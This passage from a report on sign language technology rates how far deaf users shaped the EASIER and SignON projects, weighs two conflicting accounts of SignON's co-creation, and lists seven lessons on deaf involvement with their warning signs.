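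Signers could also help decide what counts as a good result. Northeastern University (2026) reports that many respondents to its international survey of deaf and hard-of-hearing people were sceptical of sign language technology. One feared that hearing people would become less accommodating if they thought an app could help instead. Saki Imai, who led the research, wants the community to define success. A team could involve signers in this by agreeing on a minimum standard with them before the test, as the partners did for SignBuddy.

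### Regular self-rating

A team can usefully rate its project before submitting the bid, after each round of evaluation and before release. The deaf and technical partners should first rate the project separately, because a disagreement can reveal a problem that neither side has mentioned.

The ratings below for EASIER and SignON rely mainly on De Meulder and colleagues. A blank level means the evidence does not support a rating.

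| Stage | EASIER | SignON |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | Blank: the funding call specified a translation app | Blank: the funding call specified a translation app |
| Plan for user involvement | Level 3: EUD helped to write and led it | Level 3: EUD helped to write and led it |
| Use cases | Level 2: focus groups advised the project | Level 2, possibly 3: users rejected some use cases |
| Dataset | Blank: deaf staff checked some data, but no shared decision is known | Blank: the project invited recordings, but no shared decision is known |
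| Model development | Level 1 or 2: users gave feedback, but its effect on the models is unclear | Blank: users gave little or no feedback |
| Evaluation | Level 2: feedback improved the avatar and the app | Level 1: users gave opinions but had few chances to assess prototypes |

The change in use cases is the strongest evidence that users influenced SignON. The project originally considered conversations between colleagues or between clients and service providers, and even urgent news broadcasts if the quality matched a human signer's. Users rejected some of these ideas. Towards the end, the project limited itself to low-risk situations and chose hospitality for its main demonstration.

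The project leaders acted partly because of the users' objections and partly because they wanted a coherent demonstration. As in the Irish flight project, the choice between levels 2 and 3 depends on whether users could have blocked the plans they disliked. Overall, level 2 fits both projects best, though the planning of user involvement fits a higher level.

### Two accounts of SignON

SignON's own account supports a higher rating. Shterionov and colleagues write that deaf and hard-of-hearing people steered development and "had the final say". They report 12 co-creation events and surveys, whose results fed into three major releases of the app. Two deaf-led organisations had leading roles from the beginning. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project's first 18 months, states that the partners "rigidly followed" the co-creation approach.

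Some of this is compatible with the criticism. A project can hold 12 events without letting anyone try a prototype, and a deaf organisation can lead one part of a project while hearing researchers make the final decisions elsewhere. But the accounts conflict over development. Shterionov and colleagues say users' feedback went into the development cycle, while De Meulder and colleagues say the work received very little or no user feedback as it progressed.

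Van Landuyt co-wrote both accounts, so they don't differ simply because one comes from deaf critics and the other from hearing developers. The SignON account is a two-page summary of a funded project's achievements, which is an unlikely place to discuss failures. The critical account relies on informal observations that nobody had originally planned to document. It is still more convincing on this point, because EUD led the work being criticised and had little to gain from exaggerating the problems.

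A list of changes between the three releases, with the comment that led to each, could largely settle the matter. The claim that users "had the final say" would also be easier to believe with an example of them overruling the project leaders. Shterionov co-led SignON and helped create the involvement scale, so an outside rater would be better.

### Seven lessons and their warning signs

De Meulder and colleagues report that deaf-led organisations helped the partners deal with technical and ethical problems and made deaf users more receptive to the projects. They do not conclude that co-creation failed, but their seven lessons concern its burdens and the unequal distribution of power. The warning signs in the table are practical versions of these problems.

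| Lesson | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Recognise deaf partners' invisible labour as work | Unpaid labour: deaf staff book interpreters and coach colleagues on top of their own tasks |
| Manage expectations about the technology | Inflated expectations: the bid promises a working translator, but users have nothing to test |
| "Crip" co-creation, which means designing the process around disabled people's needs | Someone calls a meeting for the next day without checking whether interpreters are available |
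| Try other methods to reduce co-creation fatigue | Fatigue: another project asks the same community the same questions |
| Consider whom to ask, and include people from different minorities | All the participants come from the facilitator's own circle |
| Make sure that co-creation is more than virtue signalling | Tokenism: deaf partners appear in the publicity, but nobody can name a decision they changed |
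| Foster deaf leadership in AI research | Deaf people join after hearing researchers have chosen the questions |

Unpaid labour is easy to overlook because each task seems small. SignON's Spanish partners apparently had no contacts in the local signing community, so Van Landuyt, who lived in Spain, used his own network to help organise an event in Madrid. Deaf staff also had to explain accessibility to colleagues and adapt their signing to interpreters who did not know the field. These tasks took time from their official work, so a project plan should assign hours to them.

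Changing the method can make participation more interesting and more accessible. SignON staged a Shakespeare performance in Irish Sign Language that included AI tools, then discussed the technology with the audience. Some deafblind and older people preferred individual interviews to groups. The choice of facilitator also mattered. In one round of evaluation, the only group known to include non-binary participants had a non-binary facilitator.

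However, new methods do not reduce the number of requests made to participants. EASIER and SignON both began with focus groups about similar needs, and some partners found the repeated sessions in different countries redundant. Projects with the same funder could share one set of interviews, if participants agreed, and save later sessions for questions specific to each prototype.

Such coordination is still needed. In *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing* (2026), Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues, several of whom worked on SignON, still describe user involvement as perhaps the most complex challenge for sign language technology. They recommend developing AI jointly with deaf and disabled people, which will mean asking small communities for more of their time unless project teams start to share what they learn.
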